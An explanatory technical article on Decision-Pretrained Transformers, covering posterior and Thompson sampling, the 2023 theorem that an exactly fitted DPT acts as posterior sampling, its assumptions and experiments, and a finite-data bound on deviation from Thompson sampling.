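# Decision-Pretrained Transformers as Approximate Posterior Samplers: The Theory and What Has Been Found Inside the Models

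## Bandits, Markov decision processes, posterior sampling and the training procedure

A Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is a neural network that takes in a record of earlier trials in an unfamiliar environment and outputs an estimate of the best action there. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and proved that, under idealised assumptions, such a network chooses actions exactly as posterior sampling does. Posterior sampling, a Bayesian procedure with roots in the 1930s, maintains a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. A DPT's training data contain correct actions but none of these probabilities, which raises the question of whether a network that acts like posterior sampling must represent the probabilities internally.

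A "yes" could mean that the network's outputs match a posterior (the Bayesian's revised probabilities), that an observer could read a posterior off the network's internal activity, or that the network uses such a posterior to produce its output. The theorem of Lee and colleagues is about the first claim. The claims are distinct because a network might match the outputs by some shortcut that doesn't use a posterior, or carry a readable posterior that doesn't affect its choice of action.

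### Environments, policies and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, and the gambler can learn about those distributions only by pulling the arms. On each turn, the gambler chooses between pulling the arm that has paid best so far, to earn money now, and trying a neglected arm that may turn out to be better.

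A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to a bandit. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and another begins. Lee and colleagues use an MDP called Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent knows its own position but not where the goal is, and receives a reward of 1 only when it stands on the goal. Each goal location defines a different MDP. A bandit is an MDP with one state and episodes one step long.

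An *environment*, which papers often call a task, is one particular bandit or MDP with its own rewards and transitions. The *context* is the record of states, actions and rewards from the current environment, and the *query state* is the state for which the model must output an action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over an episode.

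*Regret* measures what ignorance costs. If arm $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and $a^*$ is the best arm, then an agent that pulls arms $a_1, \dots, a_K$ has regret

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right).$$

In an MDP, regret is the sum over episodes of the difference between the optimal policy's expected total reward and that of the policy the agent followed. An algorithm can do well in one environment and badly in another, so theorists often average regret over a distribution of environments and call the result Bayesian regret.

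### Thompson sampling

That distribution is the *prior*: the probability $P(e)$ of each possible environment $e$ before any evidence. After the agent takes action $a$ and sees reward $r$, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*,

$$P(e \mid a, r) = \frac{P(e)\,P(r \mid a, e)}{\sum_{e'} P(e')\,P(r \mid a, e')},$$

which then serves as the prior for the next observation. An environment gains probability when it made the observed reward likelier than its rivals did.

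A small example with two environments, A and B, illustrates the rule. The prior gives them equal probability, and each has two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, while arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.5 in both. Arm 1 is therefore the better choice in A, and arm 2 is the better choice in B.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 once and it pays. The probability of A becomes

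$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

If the pull had failed, the same calculation would have given 0.2. Each success on arm 1 multiplies the odds of A by four and each failure divides them by four, so two successes raise the probability of A to 16/17, or about 0.94, while a success and a failure cancel out. Arm 2 succeeds equally often in both environments, so its results carry no information about which environment it is. The number of successes minus the number of failures on arm 1 is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information the context contains about the environment.

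Given a belief such as 0.8, a greedy agent pulls whichever arm has the higher expected payout, which can go badly wrong. If the first pull of arm 1 fails, that arm's expected payout drops to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is below 0.5, so the agent switches to arm 2. Pulling arm 2 gives it no new information, so it never switches back. In environment A, the first pull fails one time in five, and the agent then loses an average of 0.3 per round forever.

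A pathologist at Yale proposed the alternative. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended the use of "data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action cannot wait for more. The application he had in mind, according to Russo and colleagues, was how to divide experimental effort between two treatments in a clinical trial. In modern form, Thompson sampling repeats three steps at every round:

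1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
2. Pull the arm that is best in that environment.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

After one success on arm 1, the sampled environment is A with probability 0.8, so Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability 0.8. After one failure, it still pulls arm 1 with probability 0.2, which keeps it from getting stuck as the greedy agent does. In general, it pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best one. In this example, that probability equals the posterior probability of a single environment, but the two differ when several environments share a best arm.

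Russo and colleagues use a three-armed bandit to show how uncertainty affects Thompson sampling. Two arms have been pulled 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes. The third has been pulled five times, with two successes. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have similar estimated success rates, but only the third could still plausibly be the best.

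Thompson sampling is one way to act on a posterior, but not the best possible one. If the round after that first success on arm 1 were also the last, exploration would have no value. Pulling arm 1 with certainty would earn 0.68 on average, while Thompson sampling would earn 0.644. A fully optimal Bayesian agent would weigh the value of the information each pull might provide over all the remaining rounds. Thompson sampling doesn't do this, so "acts as a Bayesian would" is a narrower claim here than it may seem.

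### From bandits to Markov decision processes

Posterior sampling extends to MDPs, with one sample per episode instead of one per step. Malcolm Strens suggested this as a heuristic in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret guarantee for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one MDP from the posterior over MDPs. It computes the optimal policy for that MDP and follows it for the whole episode. It updates the posterior with what it observed only after the episode ends, and then draws again.

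The agent now draws one environment and keeps it for a whole episode. Russo and colleagues explain why with a long corridor of states. The agent starts in the middle, and a reward lies at the far left or far right end with equal probability. If the agent keeps one draw, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is. Drawing again at every step would make it keep changing direction, and its chance of reaching either end within the episode would shrink exponentially with the corridor's length.

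The guarantee of Osband and colleagues relies on the fact that, given the history so far, the true environment and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. The expected value of the best policy is therefore the same in both, and expected regret equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the drawn environment and its value in the true one. This difference shrinks as data accumulate. With $S$ states, $m$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, their bound on Bayesian regret grows as $S\sqrt{mH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

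Until recently, it was not known whether the plain algorithm does as well as any algorithm can. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound whose leading term is $\sqrt{SmH^3K}$, again up to logarithmic factors, for MDPs whose rules may change from step to step within an episode. No algorithm can beat that rate on the hardest priors. The result holds for any prior, including those where learning about one state changes beliefs about others, but it assumes that the algorithm can sample from the exact posterior.

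### Why exact posteriors are costly

Computing the posterior is often the most computationally demanding part of posterior sampling. It is easy with two possible environments, because the denominator in Bayes' rule has only two terms. It is even easier when the prior for each arm's payout probability is an independent beta distribution, because the posterior is also a beta distribution and the agent only adds one to a count of successes or failures. Most problems don't have such a simple update.

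Russo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a service that recommends routes through a road network with 184,756 possible paths. If drivers report the travel time on each road, the posterior keeps a simple form. If each driver reports only whether the whole trip was satisfactory, that answer depends on every road along the route, and the posterior no longer has a simple update. A standard approximation by repeated random sampling can produce one good draw for this problem in well under a minute. That is fast enough for a single decision, but Thompson sampling needs a new draw for every decision, and a simulation study needs hundreds of decisions in each of thousands of runs. Exact computation is infeasible when the unknown quantity is as complicated as the weights of a neural network.

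Lee and colleagues present the DPT partly as a way to avoid deriving or computing a posterior. Training fits a network that maps context directly to an action.

### Training and using a DPT

Each training example takes four steps to build:

1. Draw an environment from a chosen distribution, which plays the part of the prior.
2. Collect a context in it, for instance by acting at random or by running some learning algorithm.
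3. Draw a query state, independently of the context.
4. Attach as a label the optimal action at the query state in that environment.

Whoever builds the data knows the environment and so can supply the label, but the network receives only the context and the query state.

Lee and colleagues used five-armed bandits in their experiments. They drew each arm's mean reward uniformly from between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each payout. The label was the arm with the highest mean. Contexts ran to 500 pulls, and the researchers also randomized how often each arm appeared, so some contexts covered all arms and others were lopsided. For problems where no optimal policy is available, they also tried labels from agents trained separately in each environment with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In Dark Room, the resulting DPT did about as well as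 the original.

The network, $M_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for each action. Training lowers the *cross-entropy* between these outputs and the labels. For a context of $n$ interactions, with $D_j$ standing for the first $j$ of them, the loss on one example is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j).$$

The label stays the same throughout the sum while the evidence grows, so the network has to predict it well both after one interaction and after five hundred. In the two-environment example, suppose the network gives arm 1 a probability of 0.8 after one success. The loss is then 0.22 if the label is arm 1 and 1.61 if it is arm 2. Hedging adds a small loss even when the network favors the right arm, but the loss for favoring the wrong arm grows with the network's confidence.

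After training, the weights stay fixed. Offline, the model receives an existing context from a new environment, and the agent takes the most likely action at each state. Online, the context starts empty. At each state, the agent samples an action from the model's output distribution and acts, until the episode ends. It then adds the whole episode to the context and starts the next. In a bandit an episode is one pull, so the context grows with every action. Deployed online, the bandit model of Lee and colleagues had about as little regret as Thompson sampling and UCB, a classic algorithm that favours arms with few pulls, although its training never rewarded exploration. In an MDP the model samples afresh at each step, which differs slightly from posterior sampling, where there is one draw per episode.

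*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, algorithm distillation. This method instead records a learning algorithm as it improves in many environments and trains a transformer to imitate the algorithm's actions, including its early mistakes. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts the two methods in one framework, where they differ in the training label. The label depends only on the history so far in algorithm distillation, but on the true environment and the current state in a DPT.

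### What there is to look at inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens* and represents each one as a vector of numbers. In Lee and colleagues' DPT, the first token holds the query state, and each later token holds one interaction: a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They left out the usual encoding of position, reasoning that the order of the interactions seldom matters.

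The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each with two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens. In a simplified form of the definition that Lin and colleagues use, it changes the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ to

$$h_i + \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V h_j,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weight $w_{ij}$ depends on how well the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ match under two further learned matrices. Equal weights would produce an average over the context, for example the share of all pulls that were successes on arm 1. Because the sum stops at $i$, each position draws only on itself and what came before, and a single pass through the network yields a prediction for every context length. The second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result back.

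Both parts add to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running total, which each layer reads and updates, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into action probabilities. If a DPT computes anything like a posterior, the residual stream is a natural place to look for it.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers in these vectors). For the two-environment example, the researcher would run the DPT on many contexts, save the residual stream at the last token after some layer, and fit a linear function that predicts the probability of environment A. Accuracy on fresh contexts would show that the activations contain this information in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. The probe should be simple because a powerful one could count the successes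 and failures and apply Bayes' rule itself.

A *causal intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that a probe reads. The researcher changes or blocks an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, in a context where arm 1 has failed once, a network that follows Thompson sampling would give arm 1 a probability of 0.2. The researcher then overwrites the part of the residual stream that the probe reads with its value from a context in which arm 1 succeeded. If the network relies on that part as its belief about the environment, the output should rise to about 0.8. The amount overwritten matters. Swapping the whole vector after the last layer would always produce the 0.8, because the output depends only on that vector, so the result would not show how the network represents its evidence.

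## The 2023 theorem that equates the trained model with posterior sampling

Consider again the bandit with environments A and B, and gather every training example whose context is a single successful pull of arm 1. Four in five of them come from A, where the label is arm 1. The rest come from B, where the label is arm 2. The network receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same output each time. If it gives arm 1 the probability $q$, its average loss on these examples is

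$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.64 at $q = 0.95$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 at $q = 0.8$. That value of $q$ is both the posterior probability of A and the probability that Thompson sampling would pull arm 1. It appears in the training data only as the proportion of labels that are arm 1.

Lee and colleagues extended this observation to a theorem about whole episodes in Markov decision processes. The theorem has conditions on the training data and on how well the network fits that data.

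### From cross-entropy to Thompson sampling

For a context $D$, let $P(a \mid D)$ be the share of training examples with that context whose label is $a$. The network's expected loss on those examples splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a P(a \mid D)\log M_\theta(a \mid D) = -\sum_a P(a \mid D)\log P(a \mid D) + \sum_a P(a \mid D)\log\frac{P(a \mid D)}{M_\theta(a \mid D)}.$$

The first sum on the right measures how unpredictable the label is given the context, and it does not depend on the model's weights. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $M_\theta(a \mid D) = P(a \mid D)$.

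The label is the best arm in the environment that produced the context. Ties aside, this means that

$$P(a \mid D) = \sum_{e\,:\,a \text{ is best in } e} P(e \mid D).$$

The right-hand side is the *action posterior*, the probability that each arm is the best. Thompson sampling pulls arm $a$ with this probability. A network that minimizes the loss samples arms from the same distribution directly, without first sampling an environment.

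The full training loss has one such term for each context length. A flexible enough network can minimize all the terms at once, because it gives a separate output for each length.

An earlier version of this argument appears in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a technical report on networks with memory. A network trained with the same logarithmic loss to predict observations from many random sources learns to average the sources' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If it is trained to predict an expert's actions instead of the observations, it becomes a Thompson sampler. The report adds that such an agent is optimal at predicting the expert, which is different from earning the most reward.

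In that scheme the network's own policy chose the actions during training, and the expert was used only to compute the loss. This kept the expert's knowledge of the environment out of the history given to the network. Lee and colleagues allow contexts from many other sources, so they need an explicit condition to keep such knowledge out.

### Why longer episodes need a modified model

In a bandit, posterior sampling is a single draw from the action posterior. Over longer episodes, drawing each action from the action posterior can differ greatly from posterior sampling.

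Suppose two environments are equally likely and each episode has two steps. Only left-left earns a reward of 1 in the first environment, and only right-right does in the second. The reward arrives at the end of the episode, and the state shows only which step it is. Posterior sampling draws one environment and plays the pair that is rewarded there, so it plays left-left and right-right half the time each.

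An ordinary DPT starts with an empty context and receives a query state at each step. At each of the two steps, left is optimal in half the environments. The model gives left a probability of one half both times and samples each action separately, so it plays each of the four action pairs a quarter of the time. Both outputs are the correct action posterior for their query state, but sampling separately loses the link between the two actions.

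The missing link increases regret. Posterior sampling loses half a unit of reward on average in the first episode and nothing afterwards, because the first episode's result, good or bad, reveals the environment. The ordinary DPT plays a mixed pair half the time, which earns nothing and reveals nothing. Even if it responds perfectly to the evidence between episodes, its expected total regret is 1.5, three times that of posterior sampling. With ten steps instead of two, it would play one of the two sensible sequences in only one episode in 512.

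*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* describes a related instability, in which an agent that updates its posterior at every step may keep switching between experts' policies. It proposes updating only after longer stretches, such as an episode. This isn't enough for a DPT, because its context already stays fixed during an episode. In the example, the posterior stays at one half throughout, and the inconsistency comes from drawing from it twice.

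For the theorem, Lee and colleagues gave the model an additional input, a list of states paired with actions. For training, they drew extra states from a distribution independent of the environment and labeled each with the environment's optimal action, which required no further interaction with the environment. When the model acts, the list holds the states it has visited and the actions it has taken so far in the current episode.

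In the example, every training case that lists left as the first action also has left as the label for the second step. So once the modified model has sampled left, it always plays left again. Its first action is still random, but that action now commits it to one environment's policy, much as posterior sampling commits to one draw.

Lee and colleagues did not use this modified version in their experiments. They describe the ordinary DPT as "a practically convenient approximation" for Markov decision processes and note that the modified version leaves some awkward design choices open. The two versions are identical in bandits, where an episode has no earlier actions to list.

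### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Let $D$ be the context at the start of an episode, $e_c$ the environment the agent is actually in, and $\xi_H$ the full sequence of states and actions in an episode of $H$ steps. For the modified model, Theorem 1 is the equation

$$P_{\text{PS}}(\xi_H \mid D, e_c) = P_{M_\theta}(\xi_H \mid D, e_c) \quad \text{for every } \xi_H.$$

The left side is the probability that posterior sampling produces the sequence, and the right side is the probability that the model does. The posterior sampler uses the distribution of training environments as its prior. The equation holds for any $e_c$, including one that is very unlikely under this prior. Both procedures would then make the same mistakes with the same probabilities, so the theorem alone does not guarantee good performance.

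*Exact fit*, the strongest of the assumptions, requires the model's output to equal the training distribution's conditional probability of the label for every query state, every context and every list of earlier actions. Lee and colleagues support it with a standard result on maximum likelihood. If some network in the class represents the true conditional distribution, the average squared error of the best-fitting network shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

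But a small average error does not imply equality everywhere, because a network can be badly wrong about a rare kind of context with almost no effect on the loss. Assuming equality therefore sets aside most of the difficulty of learning, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge when they say that the assumption lets the analysis focus on what happens in context. Lin and colleagues instead give guarantees for finite training data.

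*Sufficient support* means that every kind of input the theorem covers must have a nonzero probability of appearing in training. If no training context contained a pull of arm 2, there would be no labels for the correct output after such a pull, and the network's output there would not affect the loss. The condition matters most when the model acts online, because its actions then determine which contexts it receives.

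*Compliance* means that each action in a training context may depend only on the current state and the earlier interactions in that context, not on any other knowledge of the environment. Random pulls satisfy this condition, as does an algorithm that learns about the environment only from the rewards it sees.

The reason for this condition is visible in the probability that environment $e$ produces a context:

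$$P(D \mid e) = P(a_1, \dots, a_n \text{ chosen}) \times P(\text{outcomes} \mid e) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi(a_j \mid s_j, D_{j-1})\; T_e(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j)\; R_e(r_j \mid s_j, a_j).$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule that chose the actions, $T_e$ gives the probability of the next state $s'_j$, and $R_e$ gives the probability of the reward. Under compliance, $\pi$ does not depend on the environment $e$, so it multiplies the probability of every environment by the same number and cancels in Bayes' rule. This leaves the posterior that posterior sampling computes from the transitions and rewards.

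### How the proof works

The proof goes through the episode one action at a time. At the first step, the argument is the same as for bandits. Compliance ensures that the training distribution and the posterior sampler have the same posterior over environments. Exact fit ensures that the model outputs the resulting probabilities for the optimal action.

Now suppose that the two procedures agree on everything up to step $h-1$. An onlooker who watches a posterior sampler, but can't see which environment it drew, can work out the draw's probable identity from the actions:

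$$P(e \text{ drawn} \mid D, \xi_{h-1}) \propto P(e \mid D)\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}\pi^*_e(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi^*_e$ is the optimal policy in $e$. An environment drops out as soon as the sampler takes an action that would not have been optimal there.

The same formula holds for the modified model's training data. Given a context $D$ and a list of states with their optimal actions, the probability that the example came from environment $e$ is proportional to $P(e \mid D)$ times the probability that $e$'s optimal policy takes those actions. The next action therefore has the same distribution in both procedures. The real environment then generates the next state in the same way for both, so the same argument applies at the next step.

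It matters that the extra training states are independent of the environment. If they came from real trajectories, the transitions between them would be evidence about the environment, and a well-fitted model would learn to use it. It would then update its posterior mid-episode, which posterior sampling does not do.

### What follows for regret

If the two procedures behave identically in the first episode, they produce the same distribution of contexts for the second, and the same holds for each later episode. Any bound on posterior sampling's regret therefore also applies to the model. Lee and colleagues derived two such results from the theorem.

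In finite Markov decision processes, the modified model's expected regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $C$ times the bound that Osband and colleagues proved for posterior sampling. This corollary requires the theorem's assumptions, average rewards between 0 and 1, and training data with wide coverage. Each training context holds as many interactions as $K$ episodes would, with states and actions drawn uniformly at random. The query states and the lists of earlier states are also drawn uniformly.

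The constant $C$ allows the test environments to differ from the training environments. It is an upper limit on how many times more probable any environment is at test time than in training. If some environment is ten times as probable at test time, $C$ is at least ten. If an environment has positive probability at test time but had zero probability in training, no finite $C$ exists and the corollary gives no guarantee.

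The other corollary is about linear bandits. Each arm has a fixed list of $d$ features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are hidden and shared by all the arms, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. Only the weights change from one environment to the next. The corollary assumes Gaussian weights and noise, features of bounded size, and the same distribution of environments in training and testing.

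The training contexts come from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. With $n$ arms, the usual upper bound on its regret over $K$ pulls is of order $\sqrt{nK}$. The bound for a DPT trained on these contexts is of order $d\sqrt{K}$, which is smaller when $d^2$ is less than $n$.

A model can do better than the algorithm that gathered its contexts because its labels come from the true environments, not from that algorithm. Those environments are all linear, so a network that predicts the labels well has to use what one arm's rewards reveal about another's. The proof also shows that any sequence of pulls can appear in training, because this kind of Thompson sampling gives every arm a positive probability at every round.

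### When the source of the contexts matters

The same cancellation leads to a more general result, Lee and colleagues' Proposition 6.4. If two compliant sources can produce the same contexts, even with very different frequencies, the correct output for any given context is the same under both. Two models, each trained on one source and fitting its data exactly, are therefore the same model. Lin and colleagues likewise find that the algorithm a DPT is meant to learn does not depend on the algorithm that collected the contexts.

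This equality holds for the ideal model. A network trained on limited data will fit contexts that are common in that data better than rare ones, so the choice of source can still affect accuracy.

A data source biased toward expert actions breaks compliance. Lee and colleagues tested such a source by training a second model, DPT-Exp, on five-armed bandits in which part of each context consisted of extra pulls of the best arm. Adding those pulls required knowing which arm was best, so a pull is itself evidence that the arm is good, whatever reward it returned.

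The right choice of arm can depend on how the pulls in the context were chosen. For example, a context might contain hundreds of pulls of one arm, with an average payout of 0.6, and no pulls of the other four. The average rewards in these bandits are uniform between 0 and 1, so if the pulled arm's average is almost exactly 0.6, it is the best arm with probability $0.6^4$, or about 0.13. Each of the others is best with probability 0.22, so a model trained on compliant contexts will most likely choose an arm that nobody has pulled. If an expert made all the pulls, the right choice is the pulled arm.

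The test contexts contained 0, 50 or 100 percent expert pulls. DPT-Exp behaved much like the lower-confidence-bound rule, which picks the arm with the highest cautious reward estimate and so tends to avoid arms with few pulls. The original DPT continued to resemble Thompson sampling. DPT-Exp did better on expert-heavy contexts, so breaking compliance is useful when the test contexts have the same bias.

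It is less safe when the model collects its own contexts. For example, if the training contexts for environments A and B come from an expert who pulls the better arm nine times in ten, a model that fits these data starts by pulling each arm with probability one half. If it pulls arm 2 first, its probability of pulling arm 1 falls to 0.1, although arm 2 gives a reward equally often in both environments. After a second pull of arm 2, that probability falls to about 0.01. In environment A, where arm 1 is better, the model would never pull arm 1 in about 44 percent of runs.

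The model's input now contains its own random choices instead of the expert's informed ones. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* avoids this problem by treating past actions as interventions, so that only their outcomes count as evidence about the environment. Compliance achieves the same result through the training data.

Compliance can also fail when the data comes from an ordinary learning algorithm rather than a deliberate expert. In one Dark Room experiment, Lee and colleagues took contexts from the records of agents that had each trained for 1,000 episodes with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They list PPO among the compliant sources, which is correct if the context holds everything the agent has experienced. But a short excerpt from late in training isn't compliant under the formal definition. The agent walks toward the goal because of rewards it received hundreds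 of episodes earlier, which the excerpt leaves out, so its direction is a clue to the goal that nothing in the excerpt accounts for.

### The bandit experiments

The bandit experiments are closest to the theorem, since the ordinary and modified models are the same for bandits. The network was small, with four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 32 numbers. Lee and colleagues trained it on 100,000 examples from the five-armed Gaussian bandits described earlier and tested it on 200 new environments.

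In the offline test, each method received a ready-made context and chose one arm. The DPT did clearly better than picking the arm with the highest average payout so far, better than the lower-confidence-bound rule, and about as well as Thompson sampling. Because a DPT takes its most likely arm offline, the result depends only on which arm it gives the highest probability, not on the probabilities themselves.

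In online tests, the DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB over 500 rounds. Lee and colleagues had tried several sizes for the uncertainty bonus that UCB adds to each arm's average reward and kept the one that worked best, so UCB was a strong baseline. The DPT's performance also held up when they changed the noise from 0.3 to 0 or 0.5, and when they replaced the Gaussian rewards with rewards of 0 or 1.

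The Thompson sampling baseline in this comparison differed slightly from the posterior sampling in the theorem. It replaced the uniform prior over average rewards with a Gaussian prior of the same mean and variance, which Lee and colleagues call "partially misspecified". The Gaussian prior gives an arm a 4 percent chance of an average reward above 1, which is impossible in these bandits. The theorem predicts that the DPT matches posterior sampling under the uniform prior, so if the DPT had reproduced the baseline's action probabilities exactly, the prediction would have been slightly wrong.

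The linear bandit experiment used ten arms with two features each. The million training contexts, each 200 rounds long, came from Thompson sampling that ignored the features. On 200 test environments, the DPT did much better than this version of Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features as input. The DPT had to infer the structure from training. These results agree with the corollary, but it only compares upper bounds and does not predict the size of the gap.

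Lee and colleagues shuffled the contexts in the ordinary bandits but kept the contexts collected by Thompson sampling in their original order. Shuffling would have put some pulls before the rewards that Thompson sampling used to choose them. A prefix containing such pulls would not be compliant, and the training loss includes predictions from every prefix.

### Dark Room and the limits of the theorem

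The Dark Room experiments trained on 80 of the 100 possible goal positions and tested on the other 20. Each episode lasted 100 steps. Random contexts from the test environments had an average return of 1.1, but the DPT's return when given these contexts was 61.5. An agent that knew the goal would earn about 90, since a goal is on average nine steps from the starting corner. When a random context included a step onto the goal, the model went straight there. With contexts from an expert, its return was nearly optimal.

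In online tests of 40 episodes, the DPT on average solved each environment faster than algorithm distillation, and it reached a higher final return than RL², a recurrent network trained with reinforcement learning to adapt over four episodes. A PPO agent trained from scratch made no significant progress in 40 episodes. In another test, the goal stayed in one corner but the effects of the actions were scrambled. From 100 steps of data, the DPT found the optimal policy for all 20 scramblings that were not in its training data.

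The theorem doesn't explain these good results. The 20 test goals had zero probability in training, so no finite $C$ exists for the regret corollary. A posterior sampler with the training distribution as its prior would never head for a held-out cell and could reach one only on the way to another. A context with a reward at a held-out cell could not occur in training, so it violates the support assumption. The DPT's success there must come from how the network generalizes between neighbouring goals, which an exact fit to the training distribution does not determine.

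The experiments also used the ordinary model, which draws a new action at every step. The training labels were actions that take the agent vertically to the goal's row and then sideways. If the agent is in the fifth of the ten rows and every cell is still equally likely to hold the goal, the correct posterior over actions is 0.5 for one vertical direction, 0.4 for the other and 0.1 for moving sideways or staying. An agent that samples from this posterior at every step will mostly wander up and down in the middle rows.

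Posterior sampling would instead choose a cell, walk to it and wait there until the episode ended. This is a poor way to search a room, since it covers only about ten cells on average in the first episode, and the wandering agent probably covers more. Repeated sampling did very badly in the left-left and right-right example, where success needed a consistent sequence, but it may help in Dark Room. A high return in Dark Room is therefore not evidence that the ordinary DPT comes close to posterior sampling.

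Other tests in Dark Room are relevant to whether the model fits exactly. Changing the number of layers or the size of the vectors made little difference to the DPT's return. Cutting the training data from 100,000 to 10,000 contexts lowered the return, so this model needed a fair amount of data before its performance levelled off. Even when the return has levelled off, the output probabilities may not be correct.

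### Why equal regret is weak evidence

The bandit results give the clearest reason for caution, because the DPT's regret matched that of both Thompson sampling and UCB. Regret alone therefore doesn't show which algorithm the model resembles, even though the two choose arms very differently. Given the same context, UCB picks one arm with certainty (unless two arms tie), while Thompson sampling picks each arm with its posterior probability of being the best.

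Errors can also cancel in the average. In the example with environments A and B, let the agent pull arm 1 in the first round, and let $p_s$ and $p_f$ be its probabilities of pulling arm 1 again after a success and after a failure. Both results are equally likely, and the expected reward in the second round is

$$0.5 + 0.09\,(p_s - p_f).$$

Thompson sampling has $p_s = 0.8$ and $p_f = 0.2$, which gives 0.554. A model with 0.95 and 0.35 would earn the same reward. Its probability of choosing arm 1 is 0.15 too high after either outcome, but the reward it gains after a success equals the reward it loses after a failure. Over 500 rounds and 200 environments, such errors have far more ways to offset one another.

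A stricter test compares the model's probability for each action in each context with the probability the theorem predicts. Lee and colleagues reported regret and returns, but not this comparison. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined the action probabilities of trained models and found violations of conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, even in models whose performance closely tracked Thompson sampling.

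## The finite-data bound and the hand-built transformer for Thompson sampling

Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes a network that fits its training distribution exactly, which no real network does. Lin and colleagues dropped this assumption and bounded how far a network trained on a limited number of trajectories can deviate from Thompson sampling. They also showed how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out Thompson sampling on linear bandits. The bound covers only the network's outputs, while the hand-built transformer also specifies what each internal vector contains.

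### The algorithm that training aims at

In this framework, an expert labels every round of a training trajectory with an action. The expert may know the environment $e$ and may have seen the whole trajectory $D_T$, including the rounds still to come. The network sees only the history $D_{t-1}$ and the current state $s_t$. Under the logarithmic loss, its best output is the expert's behavior averaged over everything the network can't see:

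$$\overline{E}(a \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[E(a \mid D_T, e) \mid D_{t-1}, s_t\right].$$

In algorithm distillation, the expert uses only the history, so the average is the expert itself. A DPT is trained on optimal-action labels, so the average is the action posterior, and in a bandit the target is therefore Thompson sampling.

Lin and colleagues also call this target Thompson sampling in Markov decision processes, where it differs from posterior sampling. The history includes the current episode, so the target uses an updated posterior at every step and draws a new action each time. It would have the same problem as the ordinary DPT in the left-left and right-right example.

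### The bound, term by term

Suppose there are $n$ training trajectories of $T$ rounds each, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that make the labels most likely. For a DPT, Theorem 6 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_H\big(M_{\hat\theta}, \text{TS}\big)\right] \le c\,T\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

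where TS stands for Thompson sampling and $c$ is an unspecified constant.

The left side compares action probabilities, using the Hellinger distance

$$D_H(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2}.$$

This comparison is stricter than regret. It detects the errors that cancelled out in the average reward in the example with environments A and B, where the Hellinger distance is 0.24 after a success and 0.17 after a failure. But the expectation still averages over the contexts that Thompson sampling would produce, so the model could be badly wrong in a rare context.

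The first term in the brackets shrinks as $n$ grows. The *covering number* $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of distinguishable algorithms the network could implement, where two algorithms count as the same if their log-probabilities differ by at most $1/(nT)^2$ in every context. A larger network can implement more algorithms, so singling out a good one takes more data. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $M$ attention heads per layer and vectors of $D$ numbers, the bound on $\log\mathcal{N}$ grows at least as fast as $L^2MD^2$.

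The *realisability error* $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the best available network is from the target on the training distribution. It is zero if some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly, and more data does not reduce it. The hand-built transformer shows that this error can be small for a large enough network.

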